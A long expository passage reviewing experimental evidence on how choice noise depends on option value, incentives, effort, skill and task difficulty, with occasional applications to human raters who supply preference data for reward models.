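Half of the choices came in blocks with advance warning of whether the options would be of low, medium or high value. People chose more slowly when warned of high value than when warned of medium value, though the effect was significant only in the art task and close to significant in the other two. They slowed down even though *Evidence for the speed-value trade-off* (Pirrone, Azab and colleagues, 2018) had argued that favouring speed when both options are good earns more reward in the long run. The fitted thresholds also rose, which suggests more caution. Grabmeier (2022), in *People are fast and accurate when making high-value decisions*, quotes one of the researchers, Ian Krajbich, as saying that people approached high-value choices "as if they thought those were more important to get right." Accuracy did not improve to match, so the warnings are better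 evidence about how carefully people tried to choose than about how noisy their choices were.

These results count against any model in which noise grows with the size of the options. They also count against fixed noise combined with a utility curve that flattens as value rises, because the same gap in value would then produce a smaller gap in utility at higher levels. They are much less informative about range models, because unwarned choices at all three levels came from the same mixed blocks and so shared the same range. A range model would therefore predict equal accuracy at each level, as would fixed noise with straight-line utility. None of these models predicts that accuracy will improve as value rises.

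One side result favours a range model. In all three tasks, the fitted rate at which evidence built up for medium-value choices was higher after a warning, and the blocks with warnings contained a narrower range of options. However, the researchers hadn't predicted this result, and the warnings had inconsistent effects on accuracy.

### Replies and later evidence

Angelo Pirrone and Konstantinos Tsetsos objected in 2022 that people might be less sensitive to differences between valuable options and make up for it with extra motivation. The blocks with warnings could have produced that motivation by drawing attention to value. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022), Shevlin, Smith and colleagues answered that a correct answer was worth the same at every value level, so the objection doesn't explain why motivation would rise. They also repeated the colour task with 52 new participants and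 no blocks with warnings, and people were again faster and more accurate with the high-value options. This result addresses the concern about the blocks but can't rule out that valuable options make people try harder.

A larger challenge came from Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, who reanalysed 40 datasets, including those of Shevlin and colleagues. They estimated how accuracy changed when the options' combined value rose by one standard deviation, with the difference between the options held constant. For someone who chooses the better option 73% of the time, their estimates imply the following changes:

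| Datasets | Accuracy after the rise in value |
|---|---|
| Shevlin and colleagues, food | 74% |
| Shevlin and colleagues, art | 77% |
| Shevlin and colleagues, colours | 76% |
| All preference tasks (food, art and similar) | 74% |
| All brightness tasks (which patch is brighter?) | 68% |

The average changes in accuracy for preference tasks, tasks with numbers and tasks with learned values like the colours were each indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy clearly fell only in the brightness tasks, as Weber's law would predict. Pirrone and colleagues concluded that earlier claims of a systematic effect on accuracy may have been premature. High-value choices were faster on average, but they were also faster when the two options were equally good and there was no difference to detect, so speed alone is poor evidence that noise has fallen.

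The reanalysis weakens the claim that valuable options make people more accurate, but it doesn't support the idea that noise grows in proportion to value. If it did, accuracy should clearly fall as options become more valuable, and preference tasks show no such fall on average. Some caution is needed because many of the 40 studies were not designed for this question, and a one-point gap between two well-liked snacks may not mean the same as a one-point gap between two mediocre ones.

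Choices involving numbers could be a special case. Shevlin and colleagues also ran a lottery task, where each option listed four sums of money and four probabilities, and did not find the same benefit of high value. In the reanalysis, accuracy in this task fell as value rose, from 73% to about 70% on the same scale. Shevlin and colleagues suggest that larger numbers may take longer to process, or that the lotteries were so complicated that people fell back on rules of thumb. The result also fits Khaw and colleagues' theory, which concerns rough judgments about numbers. But results differed across the datasets with numbers, so the pattern is worth investigating but not yet established.

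### Comparing consistency across topics

A rater might compare pairs of biscuit recipes in the morning and pairs of answers about a drug overdose in the afternoon, and repeat 80% of their choices on each topic when asked again. If the noise is the same size for both topics, the difference between the overdose answers matters to them about as much as the difference between the recipes. But if they judge each topic on its own scale, the difference between the overdose answers could matter a hundred times more, and they would still repeat 80% of their choices because the noise would also be a hundred times larger.

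The opposite mistake is also possible. If the rater repeats 90% of their choices about recipes and 70% about overdoses, they may still care more about overdoses. The two recipes may have been far apart by the standards of recipes, while both overdose answers were nearly right. But a reward model trained with the standard formula would give the recipes the larger difference in score.

None of the experiments above compared trivial questions with grave ones, so we don't know how far people rescale in this way. Developers could test this by having raters judge the same pairs twice, once in single-topic batches and once in mixed batches. If raters adjust to the range of importance within a batch, their choices on trivial questions should become noisier when grave questions are mixed in. If noise is fixed, mixing the topics should make no difference.

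## Incentives that buy attention and effort

People can often reduce their errors by working harder. The explanations so far leave this out, because in them noise depends on the payoffs and not on anything the chooser decides to do. Someone who only glances at two phone contracts may pick the worse one, but adding up the charges would usually prevent that mistake. If adding up is tedious, most people will do it for a two-year contract but not for a packet of crisps. Higher stakes would then reduce noise by making people think harder, and the size of the reduction would depend on how much effort the extra thought takes and how much it helps.

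### Weighing mistakes against effort

Smith and Walker modeled this idea in their 1993 survey of monetary rewards. They defined error as the difference between what a person decides and what that person would decide if thinking took no effort. In their model, the person weighs the benefit of a smaller error against the effort of reducing it.

Here is a simple case. Suppose someone has to choose a number, such as a bid, and the loss again grows with the square of the error. The expected loss is then the stakes S multiplied by the variance of the error. Suppose also that the variance is 1/x, where x is effort, and that each unit of effort costs c. The person chooses x to minimise

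S/x + c·x

The first term is the expected loss from error and the second is the cost of thinking. Their sum is smallest when x = √(S/c). The variance is then √(c/S), and the typical error (the standard deviation) is the fourth root of c/S. Multiplying the stakes by 16 therefore quadruples effort and halves the typical error.

Errors shrink slowly as the stakes rise. Doubling the stakes cuts the typical error by only 16%, and cutting it to a quarter takes 256 times the original stakes. People lose more money through error when the stakes are high, even though their errors are smaller. If the stakes rise sixteenfold and the variance of the errors falls to a quarter, the expected loss is four times as large, so an expensive mistake is poor evidence that someone was careless.

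If extra effort brings diminishing returns, error falls even more slowly as the stakes rise. With a variance of 1/√x, for example, the typical error falls with the sixth root of the stakes, so halving it takes 64 times the stakes. In both versions the error depends only on the ratio of c to S, so making a task sixteen times easier to think about reduces the error as much as multiplying the pay by sixteen.

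The formula predicts no effort when no money is at stake. But people usually make some effort without pay, because they are curious or want to do well, and one can treat this motive as an additional stake. If the motive is worth $1 to someone, adding $15 in pay raises the total stake to $16 and halves the typical error, but halving it again takes another $240. This fits the earlier review of 74 studies, in which the first step up from no pay mattered most.

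### Reviews of paid experiments

Larger rewards reduced variance in nearly all the studies Smith and Walker surveyed, as the model predicts. They reported only "several" studies in which larger rewards also moved the average answer towards the predicted answer. That also fits the model if people's errors are random and cancel out on average.

Smith and Walker's auctions showed the same pattern. The fourth-root version predicts that multiplying normal payoffs by 5, 10 and 20 will reduce the scatter of bids to about 67%, 56% and 47% of its original size. Smith and Walker considered the fall in scatter consistent with a trade-off between reward and the effort of deciding. But the slope of people's bids (how much more they bid when the object was worth more to them) did not change significantly. Holt and Laury therefore cite the same auctions as evidence that noise is not the cause of overbidding.

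Outside the laboratory, List and Lucking-Reiley (2000) sold nearly $10,000 worth of sports cards in sealed-bid auctions for *Bidding Behavior and Decision Costs in Field Experiments*. Cards worth $70 drew more of the strategic bidding that theory predicts than cards worth $3. Bidders with more experience of such auctions also bid more strategically, as one would expect if experience makes thinking easier. However, strategic bidding measures how well people fit a theory rather than how noisy their choices are, and people who bid on $70 cards may differ from those who bid on $3 cards.

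The review for the US Department of Agriculture is less encouraging than Smith and Walker's survey. Rosch and colleagues went back to published experiments and compared the size of the incentive with the variability of the results. Overall they found either a weak tendency for variability to fall with higher pay or no relation. The results differed by method:

| Method | Variability at higher pay | Evidence |
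|---|---|---|
| Tasks such as stuffing envelopes or solving puzzles | Lower | Few studies paid more than 50 cents per unit |
| Auctions of conservation contracts | Lower, with exceptions | 11 studies, and some of the lowest-paid had the least variability |
| Games such as dividing a sum of money | Mixed | Lower in 5 of 12 games, higher in 3, unchanged in 3, and lower in 1 only with real pay |
| Markets | Lower | One study |
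| Lists of choices between gambles, or between gambles and sure amounts | Lower | Very few studies with high incentives |
| A single choice from a menu of gambles | Higher | Very few studies with high incentives |

For most methods, Rosch and colleagues measured variability with the coefficient of variation, which divides the spread by the average. This measure can fall even if nobody becomes steadier. If workers stuff 50 envelopes on average with a spread of 10, the coefficient is 0.20. If higher pay raises the average to 80 and leaves the spread at 10, the coefficient falls to 0.125. In the auction studies, the measure described how precisely researchers had estimated the difference between two auction designs, which is an even less direct measure of the noise in one person's choices.

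Their review also includes some evidence more directly about consistency. In Holt and Laury's method, people choose between a safer and a riskier gamble in each of ten rows, and the chance of the larger prize rises from row to row. Someone who switches to the riskier gamble has no good reason to switch back further down, so switching back counts as inconsistent. Rosch and colleagues report an experiment with 240 people in which 36% were inconsistent at the usual stakes and 19% at ten times the stakes. In another experiment with the same tenfold increase, inconsistency fell from 16% to 10%, and in a third it fell from 31% to 26% when the stakes doubled, but neither fall was statistically significant. Holt and Laury found that it fell from 6.6% to 5.5% when real stakes rose from 20 times the usual level to 50 and 90 times. Inconsistency fell in all four experiments, but the size of the fall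 varied a lot.

Much of the disagreement between the two reviews could come from the narrow range of pay in the experiments Rosch and colleagues reviewed. They calculated that someone who guesses at random on Holt and Laury's original list earns $1.99 on average, while someone who cares only about average winnings and chooses carefully earns $2.43, or 44 cents more. In the gambling experiments they reviewed, the gain from choosing carefully rarely exceeded $5. If errors shrink with the fourth root of the stakes, studies with such similar incentives would show only a weak relation between stakes and errors, and differences between their tasks could easily hide it. Smith and Walker avoided some of this problem by looking at the effect of rewards that each study reported.

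### Counting coloured balls

Economists now often study effort through rational inattention, a theory in which people decide how much information to gather by weighing its value against the effort of gathering it, then make the best choice they can with what they learned. In this theory, people pick the worse option because they stopped gathering information before learning which option was better, even if their preferences never change.

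Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory by showing students a screen of 100 red and blue balls. The students knew, for example, that either 49 or 51 balls were red, with equal probability, and their pay depended on choosing the option that suited the true number. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. They gained nothing by finishing early, because everyone had to stay until the last person was done.

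An experiment described in Dean and Neligh's 2018 draft tested whether adding an option changes how closely people look. Students chose between options that paid in points, each worth a one-in-a-hundred chance of $20. Option A paid 50 points whatever the number of red balls. Option B paid 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls and 30 or 40 if there were 49. With only these two options, students had little reason to look closely and could simply take A. The researchers then added option C, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made it worth finding out the number, and students who found 51 would see that B was best.

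When there were 51 red balls, the 28 students chose B 28% of the time without C and 56% of the time with it. Standard random-utility models, including the logit formula with stable values and fixed noise, cannot produce this result, because in them adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. The students must have looked more closely when the reward for doing so was higher.

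In a second experiment, 52 students answered 50 questions at each of four levels of reward for a right answer. The theory assumes that people weigh the effort of paying attention against the reward. It allows almost any relationship between attention and effort, but it rules out people becoming less accurate as the reward rises. Someone who was right more often at a low reward than at a high one could swap the two levels of attention and win more money for the same total work. Of the students, 81% showed no significant departure from the theory's requirements.

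The rewards ranged from 5 to 95 points towards a $40 prize, so a right answer was worth $2 at the lowest reward and $38 at the highest if that question counted. Only one question in 200 counted, so a right answer was worth 1 cent or 19 cents on average. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. A single person with those accuracies would give the same answer to a repeated question 56% of the time at the lowest reward and about 63% at the highest.

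Individual students differed widely from these averages. Some did little better than guessing at either reward, and others were almost always right even for a cent. Only some changed their accuracy much between the two rewards. A modest average effect of higher stakes may therefore come from a few people who respond strongly and others who hardly respond at all.

Many economists assume that the cost of attention is proportional to how much it reduces a person's uncertainty, as measured by Shannon entropy. In this task, that assumption gives the logit formula with noise of a fixed size, so someone who is right 67% of the time at 5 points should almost never be wrong at 95. Smith and Walker's constant cost of precision predicts about 96% accuracy at 95 points, which is still far above the actual 75%.

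Averaging over different people can make accuracy seem to rise more slowly with rewards than it does, so Dean and Neligh also tested the entropy model on individuals. They compared each student's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the model predicted, and in 8 it rose significantly more. In the published version, the best-fitting model allows a more flexible response to incentives and makes some numbers of balls harder to tell apart than others.

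### A game for $20 or 50 cents

The largest of these experiments used a strategic game. For *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020) recruited 834 people online in January 2020 and another 880 in January 2026 for a revised version of the paper. Each person played one game once for money. The smaller prize was $2.00 and the larger was either $2.50 or $22.00, so either 50 cents or $20 was at stake.

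In the easier game, the participant and an unseen opponent each picked one of four options. The table shows the participant's percentage chance of winning the larger prize.

| Participant picks | Opponent picks A | Opponent picks B | Opponent picks C | Opponent picks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Whatever the opponent does, B is better than C and C is better than D, so nobody has a reason to pick C or D. An opponent who sees this will pick A or B, and A is better than B against either, so a player needs two steps of reasoning to reach A. The harder game replaces both 80s with 10s. D is then the only option that is always worse than another, and a player needs three steps to reach A, ruling out D, then C, then B.

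In McKelvey and colleagues' matching-pennies experiment, players were also reacting to how their opponents played at different stakes. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves avoided this by varying a participant's own prize separately from the opponent's. The results below are averages over the two levels of the opponent's prize.

| Game | At stake | Picked A | Picked B | Picked C | Picked D | Average time |
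|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 50 cents | 35% | 38% | 16% | 11% | 64 seconds |
| Easier | $20 | 53% | 32% | 9% | 6% | 90 seconds |
| Harder | 50 cents | 15% | 33% | 40% | 11% | 62 seconds |
| Harder | $20 | 15% | 46% | 34% | 6% | 104 seconds |

With statistical controls, the larger prize raised the share choosing A by 20 percentage points in the easier game but had no significant effect in the harder one. With the larger prize, people also less often picked an option that was always worse than another, by 13 points in the easier game and 5 in the harder one. They took over 40% longer to decide in both games. The opponent's prize had much weaker effects.

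The higher stakes improved choices in the harder game. A is the answer if everyone reasons to the end, but most people did not. Against opponents who played for 50 cents, A won the larger prize about 34% of the time and B about 48%. Against those who played for $20, B still did slightly better, at 46% against 44%. The higher stakes led more people to pick B, which raised the share of participants who made the best choice against their actual opponents by about 13 points.

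Choices became less dispersed. The chance that two randomly chosen participants picked the same option rose from about 30% to 40% in the easier game and from 31% to 35% in the harder one. Each person played only once, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have repeated their choice.

Participants' predictions allow a closer measure of noise within a person. Everyone also stated how likely the opponent was to pick each option, and the researchers paid for either the prediction or the choice. About 40–50% of people made the best choice given their own prediction when 50 cents was at stake, and about 60–70% did when $20 was. Since the researchers assigned the prizes at random, the difference is good evidence that higher stakes made people choose more in line with what they believed.

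Fixed noise could explain some of this improvement without any extra effort, because errors of the same size would change fewer choices when payoffs are larger. But fixed noise would not explain why people took longer or why their predictions changed. Participants with $20 at stake thought it less likely that opponents would pick an option that was always worse than another, and they predicted the payoffs of the four options more accurately. People who took longer also chose better on average, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign thinking time at random, and someone who understands the game may find more to think about.

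The money can't explain all of the effort either. In the harder game, against opponents playing for 50 cents, picking B instead of picking at random raised the chance of the larger prize by about 12 percentage points. The researchers were equally likely to pay for the choice or for the prediction, so picking B was worth an average of 3 cents more than picking at random when 50 cents was at stake, and $1.20 more when $20 was. People still spent a minute on the 3-cent decision, though they earned about 40 cents a minute in the study as a whole. Curiosity or a wish to do well seems to have mattered more than the money when only 50 cents was at stake.

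### How fast noise falls

The table roughly compares how strongly choices respond to money in the results so far. Precision is the utility difference divided by the noise, assuming that utility rises in proportion to money. Precision would rise as fast as the stakes if the noise were fixed, and would stay the same if the noise grew in proportion to the stakes.

| Experiment | Stakes multiplied by | Precision multiplied by | Fourth root of stakes | Sixth root of stakes |
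|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and colleagues | 4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Dean and Neligh | 19 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves | 40 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

These estimates are approximate. The first comes from a model that fitted the games badly, and the second ignores differences between students. The third takes the middle of each range for choices that matched people's predictions, and treats the other three options as equally bad. But all three are far closer to the effort model, with constant or diminishing returns, than to fixed noise. Doubling the pay in an experiment will probably not halve the noise.

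Such a pattern would also arise without extra effort if noise grew a little more slowly than the payoffs. Longer decision times and the students' reaction to option C are better evidence of effort than the precision estimates. According to Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, earlier experiments outside strategic games also found that higher incentives lengthen decisions, and that the gains in performance depend on how complex the task is.

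### When thinking time has a price

An experimenter can also keep the prizes fixed and raise the cost of thinking. In Smith and Walker's terms, this raises c instead of S, so noise should increase. In their lottery experiment, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij charged participants for each second they spent on a choice and varied the charge. Their model predicts that people will choose faster and less consistently when each second costs more.

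Other researchers studied hurried choices by setting a deadline, which gives everyone the same time limit. With a price per second, people can decide how much accuracy to give up and can spend more time on some choices than on others. Raters paid by the task face a similar tradeoff, because every extra minute on one comparison delays their next payment.

Careful thought takes time, so it is most useful for the choices where it brings the largest gain. If it halves the noise level in the logit formula from 1 to 0.5, the gain is the increase in the chance of choosing the better option, multiplied by how much better that option is.

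| Utility difference | Chance of better choice without thought | Chance with thought | Average gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 0.13 |
| 6 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 0.01 |

Thinking helps most when one option is moderately better than the other. If the options are nearly equal, choosing the worse one matters little, and if one is far better, people see it without much thought. But people often learn how close two options are only by thinking about them. Someone may spend several minutes comparing two responses before realising that either would do. People can therefore take a long time over choices that hardly matter as well as those that matter a great deal.

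### Noise that remains at full effort

Effort may remove only part of the noise. Belzil and Jagelka built a model that separates inattention, which people can reduce by trying harder, from uncertainty about their own preferences, which remains however hard they try. They fitted it to data from 1,224 Canadian high-school seniors, who each made 55 paid choices between gambles.

In Belzil and Jagelka's model, effort determines how likely a student is to choose according to their own preference. Too little effort leads to something like a lapse, but how often this happens depends on what the student stands to gain. They estimated that students made more of these mistakes when less was at stake relative to the difficulty of the choice, when the task was more complex, and when they were tired. Replacing the more complex task with a simpler one raised the median student's chance of making enough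 effort by 30%.

Leaving effort out of the model also changed the estimate of the median student's risk aversion by about 50% on the more complex task, but it hardly changed the estimates on the simpler one. Researchers can therefore mistake careless choices for a preference for or against risk, even when they allow for some noise.

Higher pay can't remove the noise that remains when people are already making their full effort. Suppose half the variance in someone's errors comes from inattention and half from uncertainty about what they want. A prize large enough to eliminate the inattention would reduce their typical error by only 29%. Belzil and Jagelka suggest that people can reduce the remaining uncertainty as they get to know their own preferences, but that this takes longer than an experiment lasts.

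Students also differed in how willing they were to make an effort. Those who were more willing, according to the model's estimates, made less noisy choices in a separate set of gambles and tended to score higher on a low-stakes maths test. Some people seem to choose carefully even when they have little to gain.

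## Why the effect depends on skill and difficulty

Someone who never learned long division won't divide 8,211 by 23 correctly just because the prize goes up. The effort model in the previous section can't explain this, because it assumes that thinking harder always makes errors smaller. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, extended the model to include a person's skill and the kind of skill the task requires.

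Camerer and Hogarth (1999) call effort "labor" and skill "capital", terms borrowed from the economics of production. Capital includes formulas, rules of thumb and personal abilities such as a good short-term memory. People mostly build it through practice, over days or years, so higher pay in an experiment of an hour or two can increase effort but hardly improve skill.

Skill can also replace effort. Suppose someone has to find the cheapest route through a network with four layers of three stops each. There are 81 routes, and a person who knows no shortcut has to add up the cost of every one. A person who knows to work backwards from the destination, keeping only the cheapest way onward from each stop, looks at each of the 33 links once. Extra pay may persuade the first person to check more routes, but the second person needs little incentive because their method takes less work.

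On this account, pay should make little difference when a task is so easy that almost everyone does well, or so hard that effort doesn't help. It should help most when people have the skill they need but wouldn't use it without pay. Camerer and Hogarth cite a 1990 study by Vidya Awasthi and Jamie Pratt, who offered some people about $2.40 for each judgment problem they answered correctly. People with the offer took 5.7 minutes, compared with 4.2 for people without it, but their error rate was only somewhat lower, at 41% compared with 46%. Among people who scored well on a test of perceptual differentiation, one measure of intelligence, the error rate was 21% with the offer and 44% without it. The offer did not reduce errors among people who scored lower on the test.

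In Smith and Walker's auctions, one session of experience reduced the scatter of bids about as much as multiplying the pay by twenty.

### What the 74 studies showed

Rosch and colleagues cited Camerer and Hogarth's review for the finding that the first step up from no pay matters most. Camerer and Hogarth collected the studies they already knew of and added every article published in four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998 that varied financial incentives. They included only studies that varied pay substantially and reported the effects in enough detail to classify. They acknowledged that the sample was not random and invited readers to treat the review as an informed essay.

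In Camerer and Hogarth's list of studies, higher pay most often made no difference to average performance (27 entries). Performance improved in 22 entries and got worse in 9. A few studies appear more than once, and the remaining entries involve choices with no right answer or studies that changed something else along with the pay. Camerer and Hogarth point out that counts like these can understate the effect of pay, because a small study may miss a real improvement.

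Even when the average stayed the same, higher pay often reduced the variance. Camerer and Hogarth think it often did this by removing extreme answers, which probably came from people who were not trying. If so, higher pay reduced something like lapses. But most of these studies measured how spread out the answers were, not how consistently people chose.

The effect also depends on the kind of performance. Camerer and Hogarth describe another review, by Douglas Jenkins and colleagues, of 47 studies from applied psychology. Forty-one of them measured how much people produced, generally in clerical work, and most found that people produced more when they earned more for it. Only six measured the quality of the work, and they found weak effects. By analogy, a bonus might lead a rater to make more comparisons without judging any better.

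### Easy, hard and impossible tasks

The same payment can improve performance much more on one task than on a similar one. In an experiment by Robert Libby and Marlys Lipe, people studied a list of 28 controls that an auditor might look for in a company, such as keeping spoiled cheques on file. Some received a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, with a $5 bonus for the top five people, and worked about three minutes longer. The people paid per item recalled 12.0 controls unaided, on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group. When the task was to pick out the controls from a longer list, they got 16.3 right, compared with 15.8. People can recall more items by searching their memory for longer, but looking at an item for longer does little to make it familiar.

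In the 1960s, Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues used pupil size to measure effort, because pupils widen when people concentrate. In one experiment, people learned pairs such as "3-frogs" and earned either 1 cent or 5 cents for remembering the word paired with a number. Their pupils widened slightly more at 5 cents, and they remembered 55% of the words, compared with 18% at 1 cent. In another experiment, people repeated four digits after adding 0 or 1 to each. Higher pay again widened their pupils but did not improve their accuracy, which was already 88% at the lower rate.

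Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott studied committees of five people who had to agree on a point on a two-dimensional map. Each member had a favourite point and earned more the closer the committee's choice came to it, with 1 to 5 cents at stake per unit of distance in some committees and $1 to $3 in others. Theory predicts that committees will settle at a point called the core. Higher pay reduced the distance between the average choice and the core from 2.5 units to 1, a change at the edge of statistical significance. The variance fell much more clearly, from 20 to 7. Higher pay therefore made the committees' decisions more alike, but each decision came out of bargaining among five people, so the result is weak evidence about the noise in any one member's choices.

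The opposite happened in a problem called "acquire a company", which William Samuelson and Max Bazerman studied in 1985. In the usual version, a company is worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any bid that covers it. A bid of $50 loses the buyer $12.50 on average when it is accepted, though it looks sensible because the average company is worth $75 to the buyer. The owner accepts $50 only when the company is worth no more than that to them, so the companies sold at this price are worth an average of $25 to the owner and $37.50 to the buyer. Every positive bid loses money on average for the same reason, so the best bid is zero.

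Very few people see this without help. When Samuelson and Bazerman had people bid for real money, the typical bid stayed at 50 and the variance went up. Perhaps people had a reason to try harder but didn't know which method would work, so they tried a wider range of methods.

### More than a month's income for a right answer

Most of the studies in the 1999 review used modest sums. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much larger sums in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. A right answer could earn a student either $1.30, a normal amount for a laboratory, or $130, more than the median student's monthly income of about $120.

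The researchers used four well-known errors in reasoning:

- The cognitive reflection test has questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.
- In base-rate problems, people have to allow for how rare something is. If 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't, then a woman with a positive test has only about an 8% chance of having cancer. Most people's answers are far too high.
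- In the Wason selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. If every even-numbered card is supposed to be green on the back, and the cards show 3, 8, green and brown, the right choice is 8 and brown. Many people choose 8 and green.
- In anchoring tasks, an irrelevant number affects people's estimates. Students used their phone number and year of birth to generate a number close to 20 or 80. They said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then estimated the time.

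The base-rate and card problems each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one. The intuitive base-rate problem used counts and a diagram, and the intuitive card problem used the legal drinking age. Every student answered two questions on one type of error without a bonus, then two on another type for either the standard or the very high bonus. The table shows the percentage of right answers and the average time per question.

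| Task | Right, no bonus | Right, $1.30 | Right, $130 | Time, $1.30 | Time, $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 34% | 38% | 48% | 157 s | 213 s |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 11% | 8% | 303 s | 445 s |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | 25% | 33% | 369 s | 560 s |
| Cards, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% | 175 s | 227 s |
| Cards, intuitive | 53% | 59% | 62% | 106 s | 135 s |

In the anchoring task, raising the irrelevant number by 10 raised the average estimate by about 5, whatever the bonus. Students again took longer when the bonus was large, 121 seconds instead of 98.

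Across all the tasks, students spent 39% more time on a question when $130 was at stake. But the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant only on the cognitive reflection test, where more than half of the answers were still wrong. Enke and colleagues could rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the abstract problems, but they could not rule out gains of 14 to 18 points on the intuitive versions.

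The comparison with no bonus is weaker because the questions without a bonus always came first. The researchers assigned only the two bonus sizes at random. The extra time students spent suggests that they took the $130 offer seriously, and about two thirds later recalled their bonus exactly.

The bat-and-ball question may have improved because the tempting answer is easy to check. If the ball costs 10, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120 instead of 110, so anyone who adds up the prices will notice the mistake. Someone who puts the chance of cancer at 80% has no such easy check. Enke and colleagues conclude that people often lack the right way of looking at a problem and can't easily find it by trying harder. Within each pay level, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more right answers. Students also rated their confidence on the card problems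 at 6.2 out of 7 on average, although only 14% of all answers to the abstract version were right.

These results surprised specialists. The researchers told 45 experimental economists and 23 Harvard students how people had performed without a bonus and asked them to predict performance with the standard and very high bonuses. On average, they expected the standard bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the very high one to improve it by another 25%.

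The experiment leaves out some of what people do when a lot is at stake. Outside a laboratory, someone whose income for a month depended on a question about probability could ask a friend who knows statistics. Camerer and Hogarth similarly argue that experiments in general may understate the effect of incentives on people who have time to practise or take advice.

No student answered the same question twice, so the experiment did not measure consistency. But random slips would scatter people's answers, and about half of all answers on the cognitive reflection test were the tempting wrong one. Extra care could make such an error more consistent. If someone uses the wrong method and also makes arithmetic slips, a bonus that eliminates the slips will lead them to the same wrong answer every time. Similarly, a rater who can't follow either of two mathematical proofs may prefer the one with the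 more confident tone, and a bonus for careful work may lead them to read both proofs twice and choose it again.

### Separating random errors from a bias

To find out which kind of error pay reduces, an experimenter needs a task in which the two kinds look different. *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007) used the ratio bias, a tendency to prefer the bet with more ways to win even when its odds are worse. For example, many people would rather draw for a red marble from an urn with 7 red marbles out of 100 than from one with 1 out of 10.

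Earlier experimenters had mostly tested cases in which the small urn was better, so anyone who chose at random seemed to have a bias towards the large urn half the time. Dale and colleagues separated bias from random error by making the large urn the better choice in half of the rounds. Random errors should be equally common whichever urn is better, while a bias towards the large urn should cause more errors when the small urn is better. *Distinguishing the Ratio Bias from Unsystematic Error* (2018) also separates the two.

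More than 160 students each made 300 choices. They chose correctly 75.5% of the time when the large urn was better and 59.0% of the time when the small urn was better, so they made both kinds of error. Fitting the logit formula to these two averages implies that the larger number of marbles attracted students about half as strongly as the better odds did.

The researchers paid 56 of the students 10 cents per red marble in one half of the session and nothing in the other. These students chose correctly more often when they earned money, but their bias towards the large urn did not shrink and may have grown slightly. In the sessions where pay stayed the same, the bias fell with practice, from 12 percentage points in the first half to 8 in the second, while overall accuracy hardly changed. It seems that pay reduced random error and practice reduced systematic error.

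The payments were tiny, however. Choosing perfectly in all 300 rounds would earn someone only about 30 cents more on average than choosing at random. In *The ratio bias phenomenon*, Lefebvre, Vieder and Villeval (2011) found that the bias disappeared once they removed the effects of question order and made the incentives large enough to matter. That fits Camerer and Hogarth's account, because most students know how to compare 7 in 100 with 1 in 10 and only need a reason to do it. Whether pay can remove a systematic error may therefore depend on whether people already have the skill to correct it.

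### How extra effort adds errors

Sometimes people do worse because they try harder. In 1986, Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked people to predict from students' grades which of them had won honours. They supplied a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was difficult to beat. Participants who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction used the formula less than unpaid participants did, and they predicted less accurately. (Camerer and Hogarth give the drop as 66% to 63% in one place and 70% to 64% in another.)

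Robert Ashton's 1990 study shows both sides of this. People predicted company bond ratings from financial figures, and some also had a score that pointed to the likely rating. In the paid groups, the best two of 51 people each won a prize worth about $120.

| | Correct ratings, no prize | Correct ratings, prize | Variance, no prize | Variance, prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 4.64 | 5.58 | 3.57 | 1.74 |
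| With the score | 6.38 | 6.04 | 1.85 | 3.35 |

People who could win the prize did better than those who could not, and their results varied less, when they didn't have the score, but they did slightly worse and their results varied more when they had it. Someone who always follows a formula makes choices without noise, so adding their own judgment can introduce noise as well as mistakes. The form of the prize may also have contributed, because when only the top two win, a person who uses the same score as everyone else is unlikely to stand out, and departing from it may be a reasonable gamble.

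People may also experiment too much. In a study by Robin Hogarth and colleagues, participants learned to predict an outcome from two clues. When the scoring was lenient, paying them raised their average score from 288 to 358. When the penalties for errors were heavy, paying them lowered their average score from 319 to 301, because they kept trying new approaches and lost points with each failure.

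In other tasks, people who work harder stick too closely to an obvious approach. Sam Glucksberg tested this in 1962 with the candle problem, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and use it as a shelf. When a visual clue made the solution easier to see, the chance of a prize for speed cut the average time from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. Without the clue, the chance of a prize raised the average time from 7.4 to 11.1 minutes, and fewer people solved the problem.

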